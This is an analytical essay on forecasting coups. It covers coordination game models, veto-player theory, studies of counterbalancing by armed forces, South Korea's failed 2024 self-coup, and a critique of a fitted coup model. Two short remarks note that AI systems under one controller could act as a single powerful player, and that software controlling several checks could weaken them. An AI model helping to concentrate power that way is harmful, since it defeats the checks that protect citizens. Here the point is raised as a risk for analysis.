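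Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, apply this idea to demonstrations. Citizens who protest reveal what they know about the regime, and elites considering a coup can all see the turnout. Because protest is public, elites "overreact" to it, responding more strongly than its information about the regime would justify. The model implies that this effect should be larger where the media are free, and Casper and Tyson find that protests do raise the risk of coups more in those countries. This only suggests that the mechanism is right, because countries with free media differ in many other ways. For a forecaster, a large, widely reported protest should move the estimate sharply, but the same crowd should matter less if officers elsewhere cannot be sure that their colleagues know about it.

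Governments try to control this information. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) models a regime that can spend resources to look stronger than it is. Citizens know that it exaggerates, but not by how much. The game still has a unique equilibrium, and more information can help the regime. If there are many media outlets, citizens' estimates cluster tightly around an inflated figure, and a small exaggeration can deter much of the attack. More reliable reporting works against the regime, and a given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same percentage increase in quantity. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that better communications make a government easier to overthrow.

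Plotters can have trouble believing each other. Morris and Shin consider players who can talk before they choose. If a player gains from the other's participation even when he stays out himself, he has a reason to encourage it whatever he knows, so the other can't rely on what he says. Singh's plotters need a general who puts his own name to the announcement for a similar reason.

### Regimes that have survived a coup

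The basic game is played once, but officers in many countries have seen earlier coup attempts fail. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models what they learn. If a regime has survived an attack, it is common knowledge that the regime is stronger than the threshold needed to survive that attack. Officers may then never rebel again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

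Angeletos and colleagues work through the same logic in detail. Before the first attack, an officer with a very low estimate of θ joins regardless of what he expects the others to do, and the step-by-step reasoning depends on starting from such an officer. Once the regime has survived an attack, nobody can believe that it would fall without being attacked, so there is always an equilibrium in which no one attacks again. Other equilibria may appear as officers gather new private information, so periods in which no attack is possible can alternate with periods in which an attack may or may not come. The regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when.

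If the invented regime with z = 0.6 and τ = 0.2 survives an attack at a threshold of 0.5, a second attack on the same terms cannot succeed. If officers later become so angry that b rises to 3k, the threshold for a new attack is about 0.75, and its chance of success is 67%, compared with 77% for a regime that had never been attacked. But the equilibrium without an attack still exists, so the 67% applies only if officers come to expect a coup, and the model gives no probability for that.

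Little's model adds the age and history of a regime to a forecast. It implies that new regimes should be especially prone to coups. This fits the country-year data, in which regimes that fell to coups had typically been in place for a much shorter time than those that did not. That pattern is weak evidence that officers learn from a regime's survival, because weak regimes fall early and leave the strong ones behind even if officers learn nothing. Little also finds that, among regimes that have survived their early years, conditions that seem likely to cause coups can have ambiguous effects. A statistical model that gives poverty or grievance the same weight in new and old regimes could therefore be misleading. Angeletos and colleagues show that officers learn less from a failed coup as time passes if regime strength changes in ways they cannot observe, and a unique equilibrium can then return.

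### One powerful commander

The derivation of θ* also assumes that no officer can affect the outcome alone, which is false of some commanders. Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, add one large speculator to a market of small ones. The small traders become more aggressive even if they cannot see what he does, because they know that he may attack too. The effect can be small or disappear if he is not well informed compared with them. It is much stronger if he moves first and they can see his move.

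A version for coups is easy to work out. Suppose one commander controls a share λ of the coercive weight and knows exactly how strong the regime is, so he joins whenever his forces would make the difference. An indifferent junior officer still treats every level of participation among the other junior officers as equally likely. The threshold is then

θ* = λ + (1 − λ) × b / (b + k).

With b = k and λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the chance of success against the invented regime rises from 31% to 69%. If everyone knows that the commander will stay out, the coup depends entirely on the other officers, so the threshold falls to 0.3 and the chance of success to 7%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that in an army with one dominant commander, a forecaster would learn more from his intentions than from the average mood of the officer corps. AI systems that all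 follow the same controller might also act as a single large player.

Unequal weight between groups can also prevent a unique prediction. Tyson and Smith model two groups, opponents who may rebel and adherents who may defend the regime. Each group's decision depends on how cohesive it expects the other to be. If one group is much more important than the other, its members' choices can dominate everyone's calculations, and multiple equilibria return even though each individual has little effect alone. Tyson and Smith also find that both groups respond identically to public information, even if one has much better private information. Well-informed insiders have to care about what poorly informed people believe, so a regime cannot reassure its supporters just by telling them privately that it is strong.

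### Do people play this way?

Nobody can measure officers' private estimates during a coup, but economists have tested the theory on volunteers who play for money. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which some groups received exact public information about the state of the game and others received private signals. The theory allows several equilibria in the public version and only one in the private version, but behavior differed only slightly between them. People followed cutoff rules in both versions, and their behavior was about equally predictable. With private signals, their cutoffs were closer to the theoretical value, while with public information they leaned towards the outcome that paid everyone more. Changing the payoffs moved behavior in the predicted direction.

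This supports the formula's main implication, that higher gains or lower costs raise the threshold, but casts some doubt on the explanation behind it. If people settle on a predictable cutoff even when they have no private information, something other than the long chain of reasoning must be guiding them.

The theory has done badly at predicting the effects of information quality. *Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 160 students in 16 groups of ten. Each student chose repeatedly between a safe 20 units and a risky "attack", which paid Y units if enough of the group attacked and nothing otherwise. Y was between 0 and 100, and a higher Y also reduced the number of attackers needed. Students saw Y with an error of up to 10 in half of the groups and up to 20 in the rest.

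With these payoffs, the theory predicts that worse information will make people bolder. They should attack when their signal is above 41.4 if the errors are small, and above 37.8 if they are large. In the first round, the average cutoffs were 37.1 with small errors and 42.8 with large ones, so worse information made people more cautious. Helland and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08 for this reversal, which is weak evidence on its own, though they reject the predicted gap between the two conditions more firmly (p = 0.03). They also cite a two-player experiment by Szkup and Trevino that found the same reversal. Although the theory got the effect of worse information wrong, about nine in ten students consistently used cutoff rules, as it predicts, and the average cutoffs were within about five points of the predicted values.

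Helland and colleagues think the students reasoned only one or two steps ahead. In their "level-k" model, a level-1 player assumes that everyone else will attack, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. Their best fit has 22% of students at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 22% playing the full equilibrium. Those shares depend on assuming that the students dislike risk. Assuming that they are neutral towards risk raises the share of equilibrium players to 71%. The fitted model also treats about 94% of choices as noisy, meaning that a student is more likely, but not certain, to pick the option that pays better by his type's reasoning. So there is decent evidence that people do not reason all the way to equilibrium, but not much evidence about how far they get.

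Baker and colleagues cite a more recent experiment, *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024), as giving only limited support to the theory's choice of equilibrium. The theory predicts a high proportion of choices correctly when all players have the same payoffs, but when their payoffs differ, it predicts poorly and gets the direction of some effects wrong. The best predictor in those games is the simple rule of treating every distribution of the other players' actions as equally likely and choosing the best reply.

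The simple rule and the full theory give the same threshold when players are identical, which is why the uniform belief could serve as a shortcut in deriving b/(b + k). Real officers have different payoffs, so the two thresholds can differ. Suppose that reluctant officers with b = k/3 hold 80% of the coercive weight and eager ones with b = 3k hold the rest. With negligible errors, the full theory's threshold is the weighted average of the two groups' own thresholds, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. Under the simple rule, the reluctant officers join only if θ is at most 0.25. The eager ones would join against stronger regimes, but their 20% is too little to win, so the threshold is 0.25. For the invented regime, the chance of success is 11% under the full theory and 4% under the simple rule. Heinemann's results favor the simple rule, which is also easier to use.

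Details that the theory ignores can also affect how people play. Rigos (2022) changed only the visual layout of a two-player investment game, and average play moved from the risk-dominant outcome towards the one that paid more. In *Sunspots in Global Games* (Heinemann and Moradi, 2018), players could pay to read an announcement that had no bearing on their payoffs. Most groups, but not all, learned to ignore it and converged on the theory's strategies.

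Students in a laboratory also differ from officers in a coup in ways that could raise or lower the threshold. The students could practise over several rounds and had little to lose. Officers usually get one chance, with their lives at stake, but they know one another and may have talked beforehand.

The experiments justify some confidence that people use cutoffs and that those cutoffs respond to payoffs, but not enough to read θ* to two decimal places. For the invented regime with b = k, an error of 0.1 in θ* moves the chance of success from 31% down to 16% or up to 50%. A forecaster who uses the formula should report a range at least that wide, and a wider one if b, k or the strength of the regime is also uncertain.

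## Whose acquiescence does a seizure of power need?

In the global game, coercive weight is interchangeable. If a regime falls once 60% of the weight joins an attack, it doesn't matter which 60% joins. Real plotters may succeed without one of ten tank battalions, yet fail if the missing one guards the palace. Veto-player models start with people like that battalion's commander, who can stop the seizure by refusing, whatever everyone else does.

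### Tsebelis on lawful change

The idea of a veto player comes from research on legislation. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before policy can change. Political scientists had usually compared countries using pairs of categories, such as presidential and parliamentary, and he wanted a single scale for all of them. He argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united.

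An invented example shows why. Suppose policy lies on a line, with the current policy at 0, and each player prefers whatever is closer to his own ideal. A player whose ideal is 2 will accept any policy between 0 and 4, and one whose ideal is 5 will accept any between 0 and 10. If both must agree, only policies between 0 and 4 can pass. Tsebelis calls this range the "winset" of the status quo and treats a small winset as a sign that policy is hard to change. Adding a third player at 1 would shrink the winset to the range from 0 to 2. If the third player were at −1 instead, no change could pass, because he would accept only policies between −2 and 0.

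A third player at 3 makes no difference, because he accepts anything between 0 and 6, which includes everything the first two could already agree on. This is an example of the absorption rule, which says that a new player adds no constraint if his ideal lies among those of the existing players. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) proves the rule for any number of dimensions. Suppose the existing players all prefer some new policy X to the current one and the newcomer does not. A boundary halfway between the two policies, at right angles to the line joining them, then separates the existing players, who are all on X's side, from the newcomer. His ideal therefore cannot lie among theirs.

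The rule affects any count of checks and balances. A French president counts as an additional obstacle only when he or she comes from the camp opposed to the parliamentary majority. When François Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, the government passed the same measures through parliament as laws, which he could not veto. Coup plotters also look for ways around veto players.

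The theory has done fairly well with legislation. In sixteen European countries, Tsebelis found fewer significant labour laws where the veto players were further apart ideologically.

### Formal and de facto vetoes

Tsebelis built his general count of veto players from institutions and parties that exist in every democracy. He set aside courts, influential ministers and army officials because they have a veto in some systems and not in others, though he later allows for constitutional courts. For an unlawful seizure, those he set aside may matter most. A formal veto player has a legal right to block a change, while a de facto veto player can block it in practice. Powell (2014) points out in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that legal limits on an army work only if the army is willing to obey them.

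Zaire's generals had a de facto veto in 1966. President Mobutu had made Leonard Mulamba prime minister, but the army high command objected, so Mobutu dismissed Mulamba that October and had to agree not to make him defence minister. According to Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, Mobutu had built up a more professional army and then become afraid of it.

The usual candidates for veto players in a seizure of power are the commanders of units near the capital, the police, the legislature, the courts, the civil servants who run the ministries and the treasury, the broadcasters, and any foreign government that supplies money or arms. Few of them have a veto everywhere. For example, a state broadcaster with a monopoly came much closer to having one than any single channel does now.

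Legislators who do nothing leave the current policy in place. Tsebelis gives the example of amendments in the European Parliament that need a majority of all members, present or not, so if half are away, everyone in the room has to vote in favour. But an official who is absent or undecided on the night of a seizure helps the plotters, because they need only acquiescence.

Refusing may not preserve the old order either. Tsebelis remarks that players compare a proposal with the "default solution", whatever happens if they fail to agree. Once troops are on the streets, the default could be a battle within the army. A general whose ideal is 2 on the line used above would reject a new regime at 6 if the alternative were the old one at 0, since 6 is four units from his ideal and 0 is only two. If the alternative is a civil war at −3, five units away, he accepts the regime at 6. Plotters can therefore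 create a crisis to win over a general who would otherwise have opposed them. Singh similarly assumes that officers would rather lose than split the army. In support of this assumption, Powell's 2014 article cites a list of coups in which more than half of the successful ones were bloodless.

### Multiplying the chances

The simplest probability model supposes that plotters need every veto player to acquiesce and that each decides independently. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then the product of the individual chances:

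P(S | A) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With eight players who each acquiesce with probability 0.8, the result is 0.8⁸, or 0.17. Each of them will probably give way, but the seizure will probably fail. (All the probabilities here are illustrations.)

If the same eight players always make the same choice, the probability that all of them acquiesce is 0.8. It cannot be higher, because all eight cannot acquiesce more often than any one of them does. It can be as low as 0, because each player refuses 20% of the time, and if the refusals of five players never coincided, one of the five would always be refusing. A forecaster who knows that each player's chance of acquiescing is exactly 0.8, but not how the decisions are related, can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.8.

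A simple model of the cases between independent and fully shared decisions lets c be the probability that a shared cause, such as an order from one respected general, decides for everybody at once. The rest of the time, each player decides alone. Each player's individual chance is still 0.8.

| Chance of a shared decision (c) | 4 players | 8 players | 16 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
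| 0.25 | 51% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With c at 0.5, doubling the number of players from 8 to 16 lowers the plotters' chances from 48% to 41%. Keeping eight players and halving c lowers them to 33%. Dependence between players therefore matters as much as their number. A constitution with many checks may offer little protection if the same party, general or piece of software controls all of them.

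As with the absorption rule, a player who acquiesces whenever the others do need not be counted, because the probability that he acquiesces is 1 once they have. A court whose judges always side with the army, for example, is legally a separate institution but does not make a coup any harder.

Past success rates are little help in estimating how much veto players' decisions depend on one another. About half of coup attempts succeed. Eight independent players would produce that rate if each acquiesced 92% of the time, and so would eight players who always moved together and acquiesced half the time. Adding a ninth veto player would affect the success rate differently in the two cases.

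### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol's failed self-coup shows how the players affect one another. The table lists those whose acquiescence he needed, or might have needed, and what they did. Its sources are the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) and Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean ex-president Yoon appeals insurrection verdict* (2026).

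| Player | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Cabinet | Did not stop the declaration, but lifted martial law after the Assembly's vote |
| Soldiers and police | Blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through |
| National Assembly | Voted to end martial law |
| Television | Carried Yoon's late-night address |
| Public | Protested at once |
| United States | Was caught off guard |
| Constitutional Court | Removed Yoon from office in April 2025 |
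| Presidential security forces | Resisted his arrest, weeks after his impeachment |

Cabinet members had a formal right to deliberate before Yoon declared martial law, but he bypassed it. He called 11 of them to his office shortly beforehand, and several, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, have testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. The Seoul High Court found that he had violated the rights of nine others by failing to call them or notifying them too late. The ministers' acquiescence that evening is therefore weak evidence of how they would have voted.

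Yoon could not bypass the Assembly in this way, because the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of its 300 members, or 151, demand it. His side tried to stop the members from meeting, and the Seoul Central District Court later found that the purpose of the insurrection was to "paralyse" the Assembly. 190 members got inside, so the blockade would have had to keep out another 40 to prevent a majority.

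A blockade can fail because there are too few troops or because the troops don't try very hard, and the difference matters for the model. If the troops were outnumbered, the legislators stopped a self-coup in which the security forces had acquiesced. If the troops held back, the legislators' veto worked partly because the troops let it, so the legislators' decision and the troops' decision were not independent. In either case, the formal veto worked only because enough people could reach the chamber and others then obeyed the result.

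The vote also changed what other people could expect, because it was public and unanimous among those present. The 18 members from Yoon's own party were not needed to reach 151, but their votes made it obvious that his side was divided. The ministers, who had not stopped the declaration, lifted martial law about six hours after Yoon announced it. A forecast that multiplied separate probabilities for the Assembly, the Cabinet and the army would have missed this link, since the Cabinet's decision followed directly from the Assembly's.

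The courts acted too late to stop the seizure on the night, but they have since ruled on parts of it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it found that his decree lacked legal grounds and had not followed required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating the ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the martial law proclamation, and using the presidential security forces to resist arrest. That ruling is final, but he has appealed the life sentence he received in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* gives 26 January 2027 as the date for the appeal ruling. Yoon maintains that the decree was a lawful use of his powers. In the global game, punishments like these affect the next attempt by raising k, the loss from joining a seizure that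 fails.

### Adding armed veto players on purpose

Rulers who fear their army often create other armed forces outside its command, such as presidential guards or militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In veto-player terms, this adds players, and researchers can check whether coups then fail more often.

Mobutu did this on a large scale after the Mulamba affair. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the 90th percentile of the measures that Powell used, and Mobutu held power for over 30 years. In a 1999 study of Arab regimes that Powell cites, Quinlivan argued that rulers such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi survived largely because they relied on their own ethnic group, or its close allies, in the security forces. But studies of rulers who survived cannot show that counterbalancing saved them, because others may have tried it and fallen.

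Powell's 2012 dissertation compared 151 states from 1962 to 2008. His model estimates the chances of a coup attempt and of its success together, so the estimate for success accounts for only some countries having had attempts. He tested three measures of counterbalancing: the paramilitary share of all armed personnel, the number of separate ground-combat forces, and an older index that combines personnel with organisations. None had a statistically significant effect on attempts, but all were associated with a lower chance of success. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the combined index lowered the chance of success from 0.69 to 0.36. Having more ground forces lowered it from 0.77 to 0.22, and a larger paramilitary share cut it by 31%.

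The estimate for the combined index is weak because missing data removed 49 countries and more than 71% of the observations. The other two measures cover more cases and give results in the same direction. Higher spending per soldier, by contrast, was associated with both fewer attempts and a lower chance of success. When spending rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the yearly chance of an attempt fell from 0.033 to 0.019.

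De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used new data on security forces and reached a similar conclusion about success. According to Hamilton College's summary of the article, counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her later book, which covers 110 countries over fifty years, De Bruin (2021) says that new security forces can breed resentment in the army and provoke the attempts they are meant to defeat. They also make an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

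Some of the link between new counterweights and coup attempts may exist because rulers have most reason to create a guard when they already expect a coup. Attempts would also have to rise a lot to cancel the benefit of counterbalancing. If a country has attempts in 6% of years and counterbalancing lowers their success rate from 0.69 to 0.36, as in Powell's estimate, attempts would have to rise to 11.5% of years for successful coups to be as common as before. De Bruin may still be right that the ruler is no safer overall, since a civil war can also end a regime.

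Powell and De Bruin disagree about how counterbalancing works. Powell thinks it mostly creates coordination problems, because soldiers in separate organisations find it harder to plot together and plotters cannot be sure of other units' support. De Bruin thinks its main effect is to give some soldiers a reason to resist. She examined sixteen attempts, twelve failed and four successful, and found the threat of resistance much more prominent than coordination problems, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Sixteen cases are not many, but the statistical evidence also tends to support her view. If separate forces mainly made plotting harder, there should be fewer attempts, and neither of them finds that.

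De Bruin's explanation also fits the absorption rule. Suppose the army's leaders acquiesce with probability 0.8. If plotters also need an army battalion that follows the leaders 95% of the time, their chances fall only to 0.76. If they instead need a palace guard whose men would lose their posts under the new regime and would stand aside only 30% of the time, their chances fall to 0.24. The ruler has added one armed body in both cases, but only the battalion is close to being absorbed.

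A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, is more sceptical of counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, based on his own work with colleagues. He considers his view consistent with De Bruin's findings, presumably because she does not find fewer attempts either. He would have liked to see how the results for coup success change with different measures of counterbalancing. Powell's three measures give effects of quite different sizes, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

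None of this should carry over directly to self-coups, which De Bruin's book excludes. A presidential guard that protects the leader from the army can also protect him from the law, as Yoon's security forces tried to do. Such a guard could therefore help a self-coup succeed, even if it makes coups against the leader less likely to succeed.

The counterbalancing studies test only part of the veto-player model, because their measures count armed bodies and leave out courts, legislatures and broadcasters. Tsebelis counts chambers, presidents and parties, and predicts more broadly that presidential regimes with many veto players will be less stable because they cannot adapt when circumstances change. If that is right, formal vetoes could make coup attempts more common even while de facto vetoes make them less likely to succeed. A study that added the two kinds of veto together might then find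 no effect.

A direct test would need a list of who could have stopped each seizure, drawn up without knowledge of the outcome. Researchers who start from the outcome will tend to count anyone who stopped a coup as a veto player and overlook people who could have stopped one but did not. The model would then fit every case regardless of what happened, so it could not be used to predict outcomes.

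### How the two kinds of model fit together

The multiplication model is an extreme version of the threshold in the global game, because it assumes that plotters need everyone on the list. If they need only a certain number of players, and any will do, their chances rise quickly. When each of eight players independently has a 0.8 probability of acquiescing, the chance that all eight do is 17%, the chance that at least six do is 80%, and the chance that at least five do is 94%. Most states probably have a few players whom plotters must have and many whom they can replace.

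Expectations can also give a replaceable player a veto. Consider again the commander who controls 40% of the coercive weight. The success threshold is 0.7 if he joins whenever his forces would make the difference, and 0.3 if everyone knows he will stay out, so his refusal saves any regime with a strength between 0.3 and 0.7. The other officers lack the weight to win without him only if the regime's strength is above 0.6. Between 0.3 and 0.6 they could win, but they don't act because each expects too few of the others to join. His veto over coups against those regimes would not be apparent from a list of units and weapons.

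Coordination also explains much of the dependence between players' choices. Suppose the plotters make a broadcast that has a 75% chance of making them look like winners. If it does, each of eight players acquiesces with probability 0.95, and if it does not, with probability 0.35. Each player's overall chance of acquiescing is still 0.8, but the chance that all eight acquiesce is about 50%, three times the 17% we would get by treating their choices as independent. No player takes orders from another, but they all watch the same broadcast and draw the same conclusion about what the others will do.

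The two methods also lead forecasters to revise their estimates differently when circumstances change. Suppose the government finds a way to answer the broadcast, so that it has only an even chance of working. Each player's overall chance of acquiescing falls to 0.65. A forecaster who models the broadcast would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. One who multiplies the individual chances would lower it from 17% to 3% and wrongly conclude that the danger had almost passed.

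## What happens when a coordination model is fitted to real coups?

The payoffs and regime strengths so far have all been invented. Baker and colleagues estimate them from the historical record of coups. Economists had already fitted similar models, but to bank runs and debt runs rather than the overthrow of regimes.

### Three parts and the data behind them

The model treats each country-year as a separate game with two stages. In the first, everyone who might take part sees the average benefit of a successful coup, b. If b is zero or negative, no one attempts a coup. If b is positive, an attempt takes place, and the second stage, the global game described earlier, determines whether it succeeds.

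| Part of the model | What it affects | Data that identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of a coup (b) | Whether anyone makes an attempt, and how high θ* is | Years with and without an attempt |
| Average regime strength (z) | Whether an attempt succeeds | Successes and failures among attempts |
| Error in private information (σ) | How many people join a losing coup or miss a winning one | Large attacks that failed and small ones that succeeded |

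Benefits and strength each depend on a weighted sum of the country's traits from the year before, plus a random component with a standard deviation of 1. The loss from joining a failed coup, k, is set to 1, so b is what participants gain for each unit they stand to lose. The chance of an attempt is Φ(B), where B is the benefit predicted from a country's traits. An attempt succeeds with probability Φ(θ* − z).

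The model has a simple version, in which private errors are negligible and θ* is b/(1 + b), and a full version that also estimates σ. Without country traits, the simple version estimates B at −1.42 and z at 0.40. These values reproduce the historical averages of a coup attempt in 7.8% of country-years and a success rate of about 45%.

It is harder to tell benefits and strength apart, because a trait such as income could work through either. Baker and colleagues use an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects one part of the model and not the other. They assume that coup-proofing (arrangements that rulers make to protect themselves from their own armies) affects a regime's strength but not what plotters would gain by overthrowing it. Under this assumption, if coups are equally attractive in two countries and only one has coup-proofed its army, a difference in success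 rates must come from strength.

This assumption is open to doubt, because coup-proofing often means favouring some officers over others, and those passed over have more to gain from a coup. But it may not matter much. When Baker and colleagues drop the restriction and let coup-proofing affect benefits as well, the estimated effect on benefits is close to zero and the other estimates barely change. They count this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the results rest mainly on another assumption, that attempts depend on benefits alone. They say this one plays "a role akin to an exclusion restriction", and they keep it in every specification.

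### The estimates

Missing data reduce the sample to 5,076 country-years, with 398 attempts and 173 successes. Attempts are less common in countries that are richer, faster-growing or more democratic, and under regimes that have lasted longer. The model attributes all four patterns to lower benefits. To give a sense of size, take a country with a 5% chance of an attempt each year. The preferred estimates imply that doubling its income per head would lower the chance to 3.8%, and so would adding 20 years to the age of the regime. If growth were ten percentage points slower, the chance would rise to 6.6%. (These conversions are illustrations calculated from the published coefficients.)

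None of the four traits has a clear effect on regime strength in the main specifications, partly because the model uses all 5,076 country-years to estimate benefits but only the 398 attempts to estimate strength. In the simple version, the effect of growth on strength has a standard error of 0.93, so the true effect could be larger in magnitude than the estimated effect on benefits, which is −1.42. The full version is more precise, but some of that precision comes from questionable data on the size of attacks. The claim that these traits act mainly through benefits therefore partly reflects the larger amount of data available for estimating benefits.

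Baker and colleagues also examined why coup attempts have become rarer. In both versions of their model, attempts have declined because the benefits of a coup have fallen. Income, growth and democracy explain only part of the decline. A country with a 10% chance of an attempt in 1960 would have a 2.4% chance in 2010, even if its measured traits stayed the same. In the simple version, regimes have also become stronger, but in the full version that trend disappears and private information has become less accurate instead.

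They then simulate how the number of coups would change if one trait were different. They draw 200 sets of random components consistent with what actually happened, raise the trait by one standard deviation and count the coups again.

| Change of one standard deviation | Attempts | Failures | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (observed) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 (−7%) | 207 (−8%) | 163 (−6%) |
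| More coup-proofing | 398 (no change) | 198 (−12%) | 200 (+16%) |
| More reliable information | 398 (no change) | 225 (−0.2%) | 173 (+0.2%) |

Baker and colleagues present these results as illustrations of the model, not as definitive effects. The exercise holds growth and the age of regimes fixed, for instance, though more democracy might change either.

The 7% figure for democracy also looks too small. Democracy is measured on the Polity index, where one standard deviation is about 7 points, and the published coefficient is −0.0106 per point. At the sample's average risk, an increase of one standard deviation would lower the chance of an attempt from 7.8% to 6.8%, a fall of 13%. Differences between countries would shrink this effect somewhat, but probably not by half.

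### Foiled plots and the size of attacks

To estimate σ, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each attack. Coup data sets rarely record this, so the researchers assume that fewer than 10% of potential participants joined a coup labelled "conspiratorial" and that more than 90% joined one labelled "popular". In the whole data set, all 198 conspiratorial ("weak") attempts failed, while 71 of the 82 popular ("strong") ones succeeded. They take this as evidence that participation is strongly associated with success.

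But the conspiracy label records a plot's outcome, not its size. The Cline Center describes these cases as "thwarted conspiracies", and a guide to the variables in the version that Baker and colleagues used defines the label as a conspiracy "thwarted prior to execution". None of the 198 could have succeeded, because a successful plot would have had a different label. The count of zero successes is therefore true by definition and is not evidence about whether small coups fail.

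The popular label has a similar problem. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, quotes an earlier edition of the codebook, which defines a popular revolt as an irregular change of regime in which a mass rebellion overthrows the leader or forces a resignation, or elites remove the leader to placate the public. Read literally, this definition includes only successful revolts. The coders must have applied it more flexibly, since 11 of the 82 failed, but the definition probably explains part of the 87% success rate.

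The paper's estimates come from the Cline Center's data, although at one point the paper credits the labels to Powell and Thyne's. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that nobody launched.

This undermines the estimate of σ. Private errors are estimated from small attacks that succeed and large attacks that fail, but these data cannot include small successful attacks, and the estimation sample contains only three large failed ones. In the simulation, more reliable information reduces those three failures to 1.2. Baker and colleagues interpret this as better coordination, but three events are too few to support much of a conclusion. When they move the cutoffs for weak and strong attacks from 10% and 90% to 20% and 80%, the effect of information reliability is no longer statistically significant.

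The foiled plots also distort the estimate of regime strength. In the version without country traits, average strength is 0.40, meaning that the typical regime falls only if participation reaches 40%. If we recode the 198 plots as years without an attempt, the attempt rate falls to 6.0%, the success rate rises to 59%, and the same equations give an average strength of about 0.04, or 4% participation. This is an illustrative recalculation from the published counts, not a published estimate.

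The model treats a foiled plot and a failed small attack as the same event, although they fail for different reasons. A plot is foiled because somebody arrests the plotters, whereas a small attack in a global game fails because most people privately judged the regime too strong to beat. A forecaster might still want to count foiled plots, because catching plotters early is a kind of strength.

### How much can regime strength vary?

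Baker and colleagues fix τ, the standard deviation of θ around its predicted value, at 1. They call this a normalization, meaning a choice of units that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Statisticians routinely do this when they study something with no natural scale, such as how much a person likes a product.

A coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, the regime's strength. Because a share lies between 0 and 1, setting τ at 1 is a substantive assumption that regimes vary very widely in strength. With an average strength of 0.40, it implies that 34% of the regimes that face an attempt have a θ below 0 and would fall even if nobody joined. Another 27% have a θ above 1 and would survive even if everybody joined. Coordination can affect the outcome only in the remaining 38%.

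Setting τ to 1 also limits how far the forecast can move. With z at 0.40, the chance of success stays between 34% and 73%, however little or much the participants stand to gain. In the earlier example of an invented regime with z = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, raising b from a third of k to three times k raised the chance of success from 4% to 77%. With τ at 1, the same change raises it from 36% to 56%. A forecaster who relied on the fitted model would conclude that incentives have only a modest effect on whether coups succeed, and much of that conclusion would come from the choice of τ.

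The check for a unique equilibrium also depends on τ. Baker and colleagues report values of σ between about 1.0 and 1.75, below the limit of 2.5 that applies when τ is 1. If τ were 0.5 and σ shrank in proportion, σ would lie between 0.5 and 0.9, but the limit would fall to 0.63. The higher estimates would then fail the check, and the model might no longer give a single prediction.

The same problem affects benefits, though less severely. Setting k at 1 already fixes the units of b, so also setting the spread of b at 1 is a further assumption. The robustness checks vary the controls, the exclusion restrictions and the definitions of weak and strong attacks, but do not vary either of these spreads. Repeating the estimates with τ at 0.2 and 0.5 would be an obvious next step.

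### Why would coup-proofing help plotters?

In the fitted model, coup-proofing weakens regimes, so a one-standard-deviation increase in it produces 16% more successful coups. This is surprising, because rulers presumably coup-proof their armies to stay in power. Powell also found that counterbalancing, a common form of coup-proofing, was associated with a much lower chance of coup success.

The evidence for the odd sign is not very strong. In the raw data, the average coup-proofing score is 1.67 in years with a failed coup and 1.72 in years with a successful one, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The coefficient is not statistically significant in the preferred simple version, but it is in the preferred full version, which adds data on attack size and so counts foiled plots as weak attacks on strong regimes.

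Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing is a symptom of coup risk, since governments in danger have the most reason to adopt it. That seems plausible, and if so, the coefficient reflects which regimes adopt coup-proofing rather than its effect, and the 16% does not predict what would happen if a government created a new palace guard. Powell's estimates could have the same problem, but in his case it would tend to hide a protective effect, and he found one anyway.

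The simulation shows no effect of coup-proofing on attempts because the model assumes that strength cannot affect them. The zero found when coup-proofing enters the benefit equation directly is better evidence, because the data could have shown a link there. Even this zero could result from two effects that cancel out, if coup-proofing deters some plotters and is also more common where plotters are numerous.

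### Plotters who ignore the odds

In the model, a regime's strength cannot affect whether a general attempts a coup, because he attempts one whenever b is positive. A general with even a small amount to gain launches a coup against the strongest regime as readily as against the weakest.

The fitted numbers show how strange this is. In the version without country traits, the median attempt offers participants a gain of about 0.34 for every 1 they stand to lose. Someone facing those stakes needs a 75% chance of success to break even, yet the attempts in the model succeed about 45% of the time. Most of them are attempts that a plotter who weighed the odds would not have launched. (The 0.34 is an illustration calculated from the published intercept.)

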